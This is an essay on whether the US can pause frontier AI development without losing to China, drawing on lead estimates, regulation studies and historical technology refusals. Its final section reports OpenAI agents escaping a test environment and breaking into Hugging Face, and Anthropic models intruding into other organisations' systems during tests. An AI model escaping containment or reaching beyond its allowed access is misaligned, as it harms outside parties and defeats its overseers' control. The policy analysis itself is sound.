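The government may still tell an executive who has the power to order a pause that the country can't risk one. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to Axios. Current estimates suggest that America could pause alone for weeks and keep its lead, but probably not for a year or two. It is much less clear that losing the lead would do lasting damage, because states rarely disappear and strict rules have usually cost economies little.

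### The case against an American pause

Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, and indicated that even America's large defence budget would then fail to protect it (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

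This argument holds only if China carries on while America stops, and if a Chinese lead would do lasting harm. Otherwise America could catch up again, much as OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in 2026.

The US government doesn't always act as if every month counts. In June, its export restrictions took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A week later, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173*, on thezvi, that the shutdown was still slightly more likely than not to last into July. Bessent himself told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", which meant considering both innovation and security, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

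For years, American technology companies have used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would put America behind China. Because the companies benefit from this argument, their enthusiasm for it isn't evidence that it's right, though it may still be.

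Bessent has another reason to protect America's lead. In May he said that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). By November he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If China is willing to talk because America is ahead, a long American pause could make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

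But Chinese leaders also worry about AI. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the analyst Lizzi C. Lee asks what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to computing power. The measures that preserve America's lead may therefore make an agreement less attractive to Beijing.

### How much of the lead a pause would use up

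Dario Amodei put America's lead over China at six to 12 months at most, WPXI reported. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

An American pause uses up less of the US lead if Chinese developers depend on American work. They train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they adopt methods that American laboratories have tested. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. For a six-month lead, that estimate implies that Chinese progress would slow to about half its normal speed.

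If $L$ is the lead in months, $p$ the length of the pause and $v$ the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed, the remaining lead is

$$L' = L - v\,p$$

The table applies this to a six-month lead and assumes that every American developer pauses.

| Pause | Lead used up at full Chinese speed | Lead used up at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 3% |
| Six weeks | 23% | 11% |
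| Six months | 100% | 50% |
| One year | all of it, and China leads by six months | 100% |

Half speed is probably too optimistic for a short pause, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale and would slow down only as they ran out of things to copy. For a six-week pause, 23% is the safer estimate. However, a pause by one developer may not shorten the national lead at all, since that lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. A delay by Anthropic, for example, makes no difference to the lead if Google or OpenAI is ahead anyway.

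In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety work "an extra year or two". Even if a rival advanced at only half speed, a two-year halt would use up 12 months, the longest lead he usually gives America. But he proposed slower progress rather than a halt, along with coordination with China and tighter controls on chips.

The AI Futures Project argues that America's lead over China is worth using to develop AI more carefully. In an example with admittedly uncertain numbers, careful pacing cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while America stays ahead. If China came close to dominance, America could speed up again. This works only if officials can see how close China is and an American developer can restart quickly.

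Officials would also need to decide how far ahead America must be before it can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer from any of them. Without a clear answer, officials can say that any lead is too small to allow slowing down.

### What an estimate in months leaves out

Epoch's comparison uses public release dates, so it misses models that companies keep to themselves. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for them. It also argues that if American companies finished their models but released them six months later, the gap might barely change, because Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. A halt to training would shrink the lead more, because America's own progress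 would stop too.

Models also improve in jumps, which makes any gap hard to measure. On Epoch AI's index, the best models with published weights have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But on Epoch AI's longer trend, the frontier rises by only 14 points a year, so 8 points would take almost seven months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the measured gap also depends on whether a lagging model is compared with the nearest frontier model above it or below it.

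The countries look almost equal on another common measure. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports a performance gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. A gap of that size in test scores can still take months to close, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch.

America also has far more computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones. By that estimate, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. America would keep its chips during a pause and could use them when it resumed.

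An American developer with poor security may lose its lead even if it doesn't pause. AI Futures Project points out that China could steal a very capable model soon after an American company built it. If developers used a pause to improve their security, they might end up with a longer lead than if they had kept going.

The length of the lead also doesn't show whether China would stop too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a race in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the laggard change course, but taking away its chips does not. A warning that frightened both governments could therefore make Bessent's assumption false.

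### Whether competition removes states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that competition disciplines states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no authority protects states from one another, so those that look after themselves less well than others fail to prosper and expose themselves to danger. States therefore tend to imitate the most successful ones. For example, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other armies copied its general staff.

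Competition mostly makes states adapt rather than eliminating them. Waltz noted that few states disappear, while many firms do. A government may copy a rival's weapons because it fears defeat, without having lost any territory. Similarly, Anthropic had not lost its market when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 lost their independence, 50 of them through violence. Nearly all the violent deaths came before the end of the Second World War. South Vietnam disappeared in 1975, but Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990, was independent again within seven months. Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest that America supported.

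Fazal also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to lose their independence. That is selection by geography, which has little to do with whether a state had refused a useful technology. Tokugawa Japan stayed independent even though its weapons fell behind Europe's over two centuries.

Conquest is therefore a poor model for what would happen to a state that paused AI for a few months. The historical record would be less reassuring if AI let one country disarm all the others, because no state since 1945 has had that ability. Bessent seems to have something like this in mind, but neither he nor Amodei has shown that a lead of a few months would be enough.

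### How influence moves without conquest

Suppose two countries have equal economies, and restraint on AI lowers one country's growth from 3% to 2.5% a year while the other keeps growing at 3%. After 20 years, the cautious country has 47.6% of their combined output. If AI instead raises the other country's growth to 10% while the cautious one stays at 3%, the cautious country's share falls to 21%. The claim that restraint would ruin a state depends on AI producing something like the second outcome and on the state going without it for years, since a six-week pause would hardly lower its share in either case.

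Influence also comes from things other than AI. China trails in frontier models, but it can restrict exports of the rare earths that America uses in missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that this makes Washington wary of tougher measures against Chinese AI. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

Even within AI, the country with the best model doesn't necessarily have the most users. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures showing that some Chinese models could do about 75% of tracked engineering tasks at about a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. Downloads don't measure use, but a foreign company that builds its software on a Chinese model may keep using it after a better American one appears.

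Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will compete mainly by applying AI in factories, robots and weapons. If that is right, a pause in training would set America back less than Bessent fears, because America could spend the time putting its existing models to use, but withdrawing those models would set it back much more.

### What strict rules do to an economy

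No country has yet paused AI for long enough to show what happens to its standing, so the nearest evidence comes from countries that regulated an industry more strictly than their competitors did. Environmental rules are the best-studied example. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that adopting strict rules before other countries can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

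Dechezleprêtre and Sato also found that strict rules encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, though the benefits usually don't cover the regulated companies' full cost. Caution didn't ruin the countries that tried it, but AI might be different if being first matters more than it does in steel or cement.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a case closer to AI. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and America in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). Relative to America, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. These figures cover only the first months, when investors didn't yet know how regulators would enforce the law.

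The rules also helped large companies at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites use, such as advertising and analytics firms. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated because smaller suppliers lost the most business. Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, although an effect on advertising suppliers persisted.

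Strict rules can even increase a state's influence. Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of that name. Companies may follow the strictest rules everywhere if the market that sets them is too large to abandon and separate versions of a product are expensive to make. The regulator also needs the expertise to enforce its rules, and companies must be unable to avoid them by moving, which is why rules that protect consumers spread to other countries more easily than rules on capital.

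In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that the political systems that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The EU, however, shapes some of those rules without having a leading frontier developer, because companies want its roughly 450 million people as customers.

### The EU's AI rules as a test

Companies have delayed several AI products in Europe. Google's Bard chatbot arrived in July 2023, about four months after its first release in America and Britain. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch, and Meta's assistant took about 18 months. Meta also barred companies based in the EU from using versions of its Llama models that handle images.

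These delays show that Europeans can wait months for a product, but they are weak evidence about the EU's AI Act because the companies mostly blamed data protection or competition law. Meta and Apple also came back, which suggests they valued the market more than they disliked its rules.

The Act may have had a Brussels effect on frontier models. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that trains one model for the whole world can't easily run its safety tests only for Europeans. But it can switch off a feature only in Europe, so Bradford's argument applies better to how companies develop models than to which products they sell.

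In 2026 the EU postponed its stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. Companies were due to comply from August 2026 but now have until December 2027, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product, according to National Law Review. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted simpler rules to make Europe more competitive. Airbus, ASML and more than 40 other European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the rules in July 2025.

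The postponement looks like adaptation, as Waltz would expect, but the late standards would have justified it even without foreign competition. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so the EU couldn't have been reacting to measured losses from enforcing them. Companies may still have invested less because they expected the duties.

No published estimate for 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the EU AI Act's effect on investment. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, predicted that it would reduce European AI investment by nearly 20%. Researchers whose cost estimates the think tank used replied that it had misapplied them, partly by treating the cost of high-risk systems as typical.

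### Capital, energy and market size

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Caixin Global. Europe received far less, but it was behind long before the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in America. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Draghi blamed regulation as well, including overlapping digital laws.

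Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness comes mainly from divided national markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Evidence from other countries partly supports her. Japan regulates AI lightly, yet Stanford's figures for 2024 show less private AI investment there than in France. China requires companies to register public AI services and submit them to security assessments, yet it ranks second only to America in private AI investment.

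Neither comparison isolates the effect of regulation, because Japan and China differ from Europe in many other ways. Comparisons of electricity supply can mislead in the same way. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips limits how much of that power China can use for AI.

The EU's postponement allows a better comparison. A researcher could compare funding before and after November 2025 for European start-ups whose products fall under the high-risk rules, such as hiring software, and for start-ups in the same countries whose products don't. Both groups pay the same electricity prices and raise money from the same investors. If strict rules were a large part of Europe's problem, investment in the high-risk group should have risen faster once companies knew they had more time to comply.

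## Tokugawa Japan and other long-lasting refusals of a technology

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI before they took effect, whereas Japan restricted firearms for more than two centuries. But Japan kept many guns and had almost no rivals able to exploit its restraint, so it is weaker evidence than people often assume that a society can refuse a useful technology for as long as it likes. Refusals by countries facing active rivals are a better guide to AI. America gave up biological weapons, Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb, and Germany closed its nuclear power plants. None of them clearly lost standing as a result, but each had something else to rely on.

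### From the first muskets to Perry's warships

By the traditional account, guns reached Japan in 1543, when a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Japan's regional lords were fighting a long civil war, so guns spread quickly. By the time Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30% of its troops belonged to gun units.

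Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil war and became shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1603. In 1607 his government began to concentrate gunmaking in the town of Nagahama, where smiths had to report to the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), before they sold anything. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they had less reason to sell to the shogun's enemies.

In 1637 thousands of villagers around Shimabara rose against their lords, and both sides used guns. After the shogunate crushed the revolt, Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries. The government expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and let only a few closely watched foreign traders stay.

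In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan could not have driven him off, and it signed a treaty the following year.

### What Japan restrained and what it didn't

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese went back to the sword after 1637 and lived almost without guns until Commodore Perry came. Kirkus Reviews described this as "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The book appealed to people who hoped the world could give up nuclear weapons.

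Historians of Japan reject much of Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings from local records. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, and its warriors had only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) explains that villagers mostly treated guns as farm tools, for scaring or killing the animals that ate their crops. One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation at 150,000 to 200,000.

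Gunmaking didn't collapse when the shogunate took control of it either. Smiths in Sakai, another centre of the trade, made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century into Tokugawa rule. By 1700 they were making about 500 a year or fewer, and the number of gunsmiths there fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 in 1715.

The shogunate was much stricter about using guns against people. In a 1610 ordinance, it threatened to destroy any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Military development also nearly stopped. From 1643 the Japanese knew about flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, but they kept using matchlocks for two more centuries. Warriors still practised marksmanship and wrote more than 200 scrolls about it.

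Tokugawa Japan limited the production of guns, their use in violence and their improvement as weapons, while allowing ordinary people to own them for approved purposes. A similar policy for AI would let every office keep using its current models but prevent anyone from building better ones for war, so Japan's policy would be a poor precedent for switching AI off.

### Why selection had little to act on

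Competition can weed out cautious actors only if some are more cautious than others, and rule by a single shogun removed much of that difference. The shogun set limits for more than 200 lords and made them spend alternate years in Edo, where their wives and heirs lived as hostages. Guards on the roads checked for guns being brought into Edo and for women leaving it.

Japan also faced few foreign threats. No foreign army tried to conquer it between 1603 and 1853, though European weapons improved greatly in that time. Its restraint therefore did Japan little harm for most of the period, but the same restraint might have destroyed Prussia, which had armed neighbours on several sides.

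The warrior class, about 6% of the population, had the most power to end the gun restrictions but also gained from them. In peacetime its position depended on rank, and the rules gave its members a privileged claim to treat a gun as a weapon. Villagers often had to borrow theirs from the local lord, under a licence. Warriors therefore had less reason to push for better guns, which weakened adaptation as well as selection.

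Enomoto describes another reason for the restraint, an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other. Lords feared losing their legitimacy if they fired on their own people, and protesters who brought guns usually fired them only as signals. Both sides wanted to keep the agreement because it protected them.

After Perry's arrival, these protections disappeared within 15 years. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords rearm. Two of their domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. By then the shogunate had also bought modern rifles and had lost much of its authority by giving in to foreigners, so its fall is weaker evidence of selection against the restrained party than it seems.

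Japan's weakness hurt it in other ways. Under treaties it signed in 1858, Japan lost control of its tariffs and did not fully regain it until 1911. But China had fought major wars throughout the previous century, and it still signed similar treaties after losing a war to Britain in 1842. The West's steamships and factories probably mattered more than Japan's limits on guns.

### American and Soviet biological weapons

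The US renunciation of biological weapons is a much harder test, because America had a powerful rival that did the opposite. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes how both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. Nixon's review began on 28 May 1969 and he made his decision on 25 November, according to the documents in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. America destroyed its stockpile but continued research on defences such as vaccines.

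The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.

America's restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to stop. Soviet leaders may not even have believed in it, because American intelligence had passed them false reports that a secret US programme continued. Those reports arrived at about the time the Soviet leadership intensified its own work, though the timing doesn't prove they caused it.

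Historians can't trace any loss of American influence to the country's renunciation of biological weapons. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union could hardly threaten anyone with biological weapons it denied having. The renunciation has now lasted 57 years, well past the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991.

American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The review suggests that the weapons could have given poorer countries a cheap answer to America's nuclear arsenal, so Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that they weren't worth having. America may therefore have given up weapons that added little to its own power but could have made other countries much stronger. A leading AI developer that paused its best model, by contrast,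 would be giving up the main source of its advantage.

This case also shows that a country can survive its own restraint without becoming safer. The United States had stopped making biological weapons, but Soviet scientists went on working with smallpox, and an epidemic would have threatened Americans all the same. The weakest-link rule applied to that danger, with the Soviet Union as the weakest link.

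### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the 1950s its military leaders wanted about 100 small bombs to use against an invasion, and Sweden had the scientists, uranium and reactor plans to try to build them. The government kept putting off a decision while research continued. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing itself not to build the bomb.

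The Soviet Union, the country Sweden feared most, already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up the ability to retaliate with its own, but saved a lot of money, which its air force preferred to spend on fighter aircraft. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb.

Sweden could take this risk partly because many of its officers expected America to help if the Soviet Union attacked, even though Sweden was officially neutral. The refusal has lasted 58 years and Sweden is still independent, but conquest is now rare and nearly all countries are too. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is now formally protected by other countries' nuclear weapons.

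So Sweden is a good precedent for a small country that refuses to build frontier AI while an ally builds it, but a poor one for America, which has no ally more advanced than itself to protect it.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany agreed to give up nuclear power in 2000, extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, and reversed the extension in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. It closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and the last three on 15 April 2023. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, Germany delayed the final closures by only 15 weeks.

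France kept using nuclear power and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the closures after 2011 cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost output. This is a serious loss for the people affected, but it is less than 0.3% of Germany's annual GDP.

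The harm from closing its reactors was too small and too widely spread to force Germany to reverse its decision. Households can't easily see which deaths a closed reactor would have prevented, and Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours, including France. Higher prices may have led some energy-intensive factories to move or shrink, but gas prices and other energy policies make it hard to measure how many did so because of the closures.

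America restrained nuclear power by no longer starting new plants, but most existing reactors kept running. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses this case to argue that strict rules can halt one industry while the rest of society progresses. The post says America built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but that is true only of plants begun after 1978, since dozens already under construction opened later. The equivalent for AI would be to stop starting new models without withdrawing the old ones.

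| Who stopped | Who carried on | What stopping cost | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (military development of guns) | Western powers | Weak defences by 1853 | Over 200 years, until the 1850s |
| America (biological weapons) | The Soviet Union | No clear loss of standing | 57 years |
| Sweden (nuclear weapons) | The Soviet Union and four other nuclear powers | An independent nuclear deterrent | 58 years |
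| Germany (nuclear power) | France and others | €3–8 billion a year | 15 years since the 2011 decision |

### Lists of technologies that nobody built

Four cases can't show how often refusals last, so some researchers have compiled longer lists. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, lists more than a dozen examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

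One objection is that such lists favour technologies of little value. For example, a bomb far larger than any target is easy to give up. Some of Maas's examples of delay aren't refusals. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for 5,000 years because nobody had thought of it, and early electric cars lost to petrol at least partly because their batteries were poor. His list also includes a 250-year Japanese firearms ban, which the village records contradict.

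Maas argues that the bias can also work in the opposite direction, leading us to overlook restraint. People remember the weapons that states built but largely forget the plans they abandoned, and those who do notice these plans may assume that the technology would never have worked. He adds that many cases of restraint may have left no public record.

His best evidence is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. This is closer to a fair sample because it also counts the programmes that succeeded. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, roughly three in four ended without a lasting arsenal. Nuclear weapons were plainly valuable to the states that wanted them. But several of the states that stopped had nuclear-armed allies, though Sweden's alliance was informal, and the nine states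 that have the weapons today are enough to fight a nuclear war.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, tries to exclude worthless technologies by looking for cases in which somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones to study. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is, because the sample excludes cases in which people gave in.

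AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

These are huge sums, but a benefit to the world isn't necessarily a profit for whoever acts. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names uncertainty about who would gain as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. For example, selling its Covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many more lives but might not have earned Pfizer much more. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps much of the revenue from a better model.

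A technology can also look worthless because people refused it. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when opposition and stricter rules slowed construction. With fewer plants being built, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power became easier to give up. If one country refused AI while others kept improving it, its temptation to adopt AI would grow instead, as the gap between Japanese and Western guns grew before 1853.

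### Judging a precedent

Anyone who cites a precedent for refusing AI should specify whether people refused to own, use, sell or improve the technology, because Japan restrained some of these much more than others. It also matters how much people at the time thought the refusing party would gain from the technology, and whether it had a substitute. The substitutes were nuclear weapons for America, a likely protector for Sweden, and coal and imported power for Germany.

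A convincing precedent also needs a rival that could have exploited the refusal and had enough time to do so. A refusal that survived only because one ruler controlled everyone, as in Japan, provides little evidence about competing developers. And if the rival could do serious harm by carrying on alone, as the Soviet Union could, the refusal may have lasted without making anyone much safer.

Maas names three features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, one institution in control of the work, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks all three are weaker or absent for AI. Cheating may also be harder to detect with AI. Neighbours soon notice a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training a new AI model can look much like one updating a search engine.

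Many arguments about AI concern pauses of weeks or months, so a refusal lasting centuries is the wrong comparison for them. In July 1974, a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, even though their laboratories competed for discoveries. They had almost no sales to lose, and a conference was scheduled for February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Most of the work resumed after the conference under agreed precautions.

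## Whether a visible AI failure makes stopping easier for everyone

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did so before anyone had been hurt. A visible failure might persuade even a careless firm to stop, and a cautious rival would then lose little by stopping too. In the past, this has worked best when regulators stopped every company within days. After the AI failures of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work. Most other American developers changed their public statements more than their practices, and by early December no new law required any of them to stop.

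### How alarm can remove the penalty

Alarm over a visible AI failure can make every firm more willing to shut down its system. Suppose one firm, Alder, stops after 90% of warnings and another, Birch, stops after 10%. If they decide independently, Alder stops alone after 81% of warnings. If an accident that kills several patients then leads Birch to stop after 70% of warnings, Alder stops alone after only 27%, and both firms stop after 63% instead of 9%. Hospitals can't switch from Alder to Birch while both systems are off.

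Customers and regulators can also punish a firm that carries on, even if its managers aren't worried. If Birch lost a tenth of its hospitals for ignoring a warning, it would lose about as much as Alder does by stopping, and Alder would no longer fall behind.

A shared event also makes it easier for firms that are already worried to act together. Each may have kept quiet because it didn't know whether its rivals were worried too. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. He wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate.

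### How alarm can fail

The simplest problem is that alarm fades. If half of Birch's extra willingness wore off each year, Birch's total willingness would fall from 70% to 40% after one year and to 17.5% after three. A law passed in the first year, however, would still apply in the third.

Other firms may also blame the accident on the firm that had it. If Birch's managers think a rival's engineers were careless, they have no reason to change their own policy. They may even see a chance to win the rival's customers, who are looking for a new supplier.

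Alarm can even increase the penalty if it mainly affects firms that were already cautious. If an accident made Alder willing to stop after 99% of warnings and left Birch at 10%, Alder would stop alone after 89% of warnings instead of 81%.

### What changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By the end of the month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to stop. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

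AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) describes the letter as a response to the intrusion and to similar incidents at Anthropic. But the letter itself is about AI that automates AI research, and calls for restraint had begun earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules. The government had also started restricting new models before the letter appeared. According to Fortune, it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

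OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that the intrusion itself had an effect. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that the breach had started a broader change in how AI developers thought about building more capable models safely. But OpenAI had a separate reason to suspend much of its work on its next model, Astra. In August it had found that Astra might cross the company's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and its rules then required stronger safeguards.

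In his September essay, Dario Amodei cited the intrusion and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He also tried to stop other developers from dismissing the intrusion as OpenAI's problem, writing that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic had little basis for blaming OpenAI alone, since it had disclosed in late July that three of its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

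Other industry leaders agreed with him within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz suggests the companies may also have wanted to prevent a crackdown on terms they didn't choose.

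Meta was the main exception. On 18 August, the day OpenAI described its slowdown, PYMNTS ran a headline saying that Meta was speeding up. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. So Meta may have become more careful about its own models without supporting a general slowdown.

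The following table compares what the companies said with what they did.

| Company | Position on slowing down | What it stopped | Still in place in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wants shared limits on how capable AI becomes | Training, for 14 days in August and 11 in September; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter security for training, which had resumed |
| Anthropic | Wants a law to slow AI development | General release of new frontier models; pretraining of its next one | Both stops, a 14-day wait before new models help with research, and outside evaluators |
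| Google | Hassabis backs a slower pace | No pause on public record | The White House accord |
| xAI | Musk backs a slower pace | No pause on public record | The White House accord |
| Meta | Sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | One model's release, for a time | The White House accord |

Google and xAI may have delayed work without announcing it. But Google kept releasing new models that autumn, so Hassabis's support for a slower pace did not obviously delay its products.

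Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI. Its share of spending on OpenRouter peaked in September, two months after the intrusion. It had a popular new model by then, and customers worried about rogue agents had little reason to prefer Anthropic. AI users were also not the victims. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and many of them may not have been its customers.

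### The White House accord and what it left out

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls, and says that America would stick to self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

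The accord did include the companies that had not paused. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its first deadlines, which the signatories and the administration agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should aim to have met to review its compliance.

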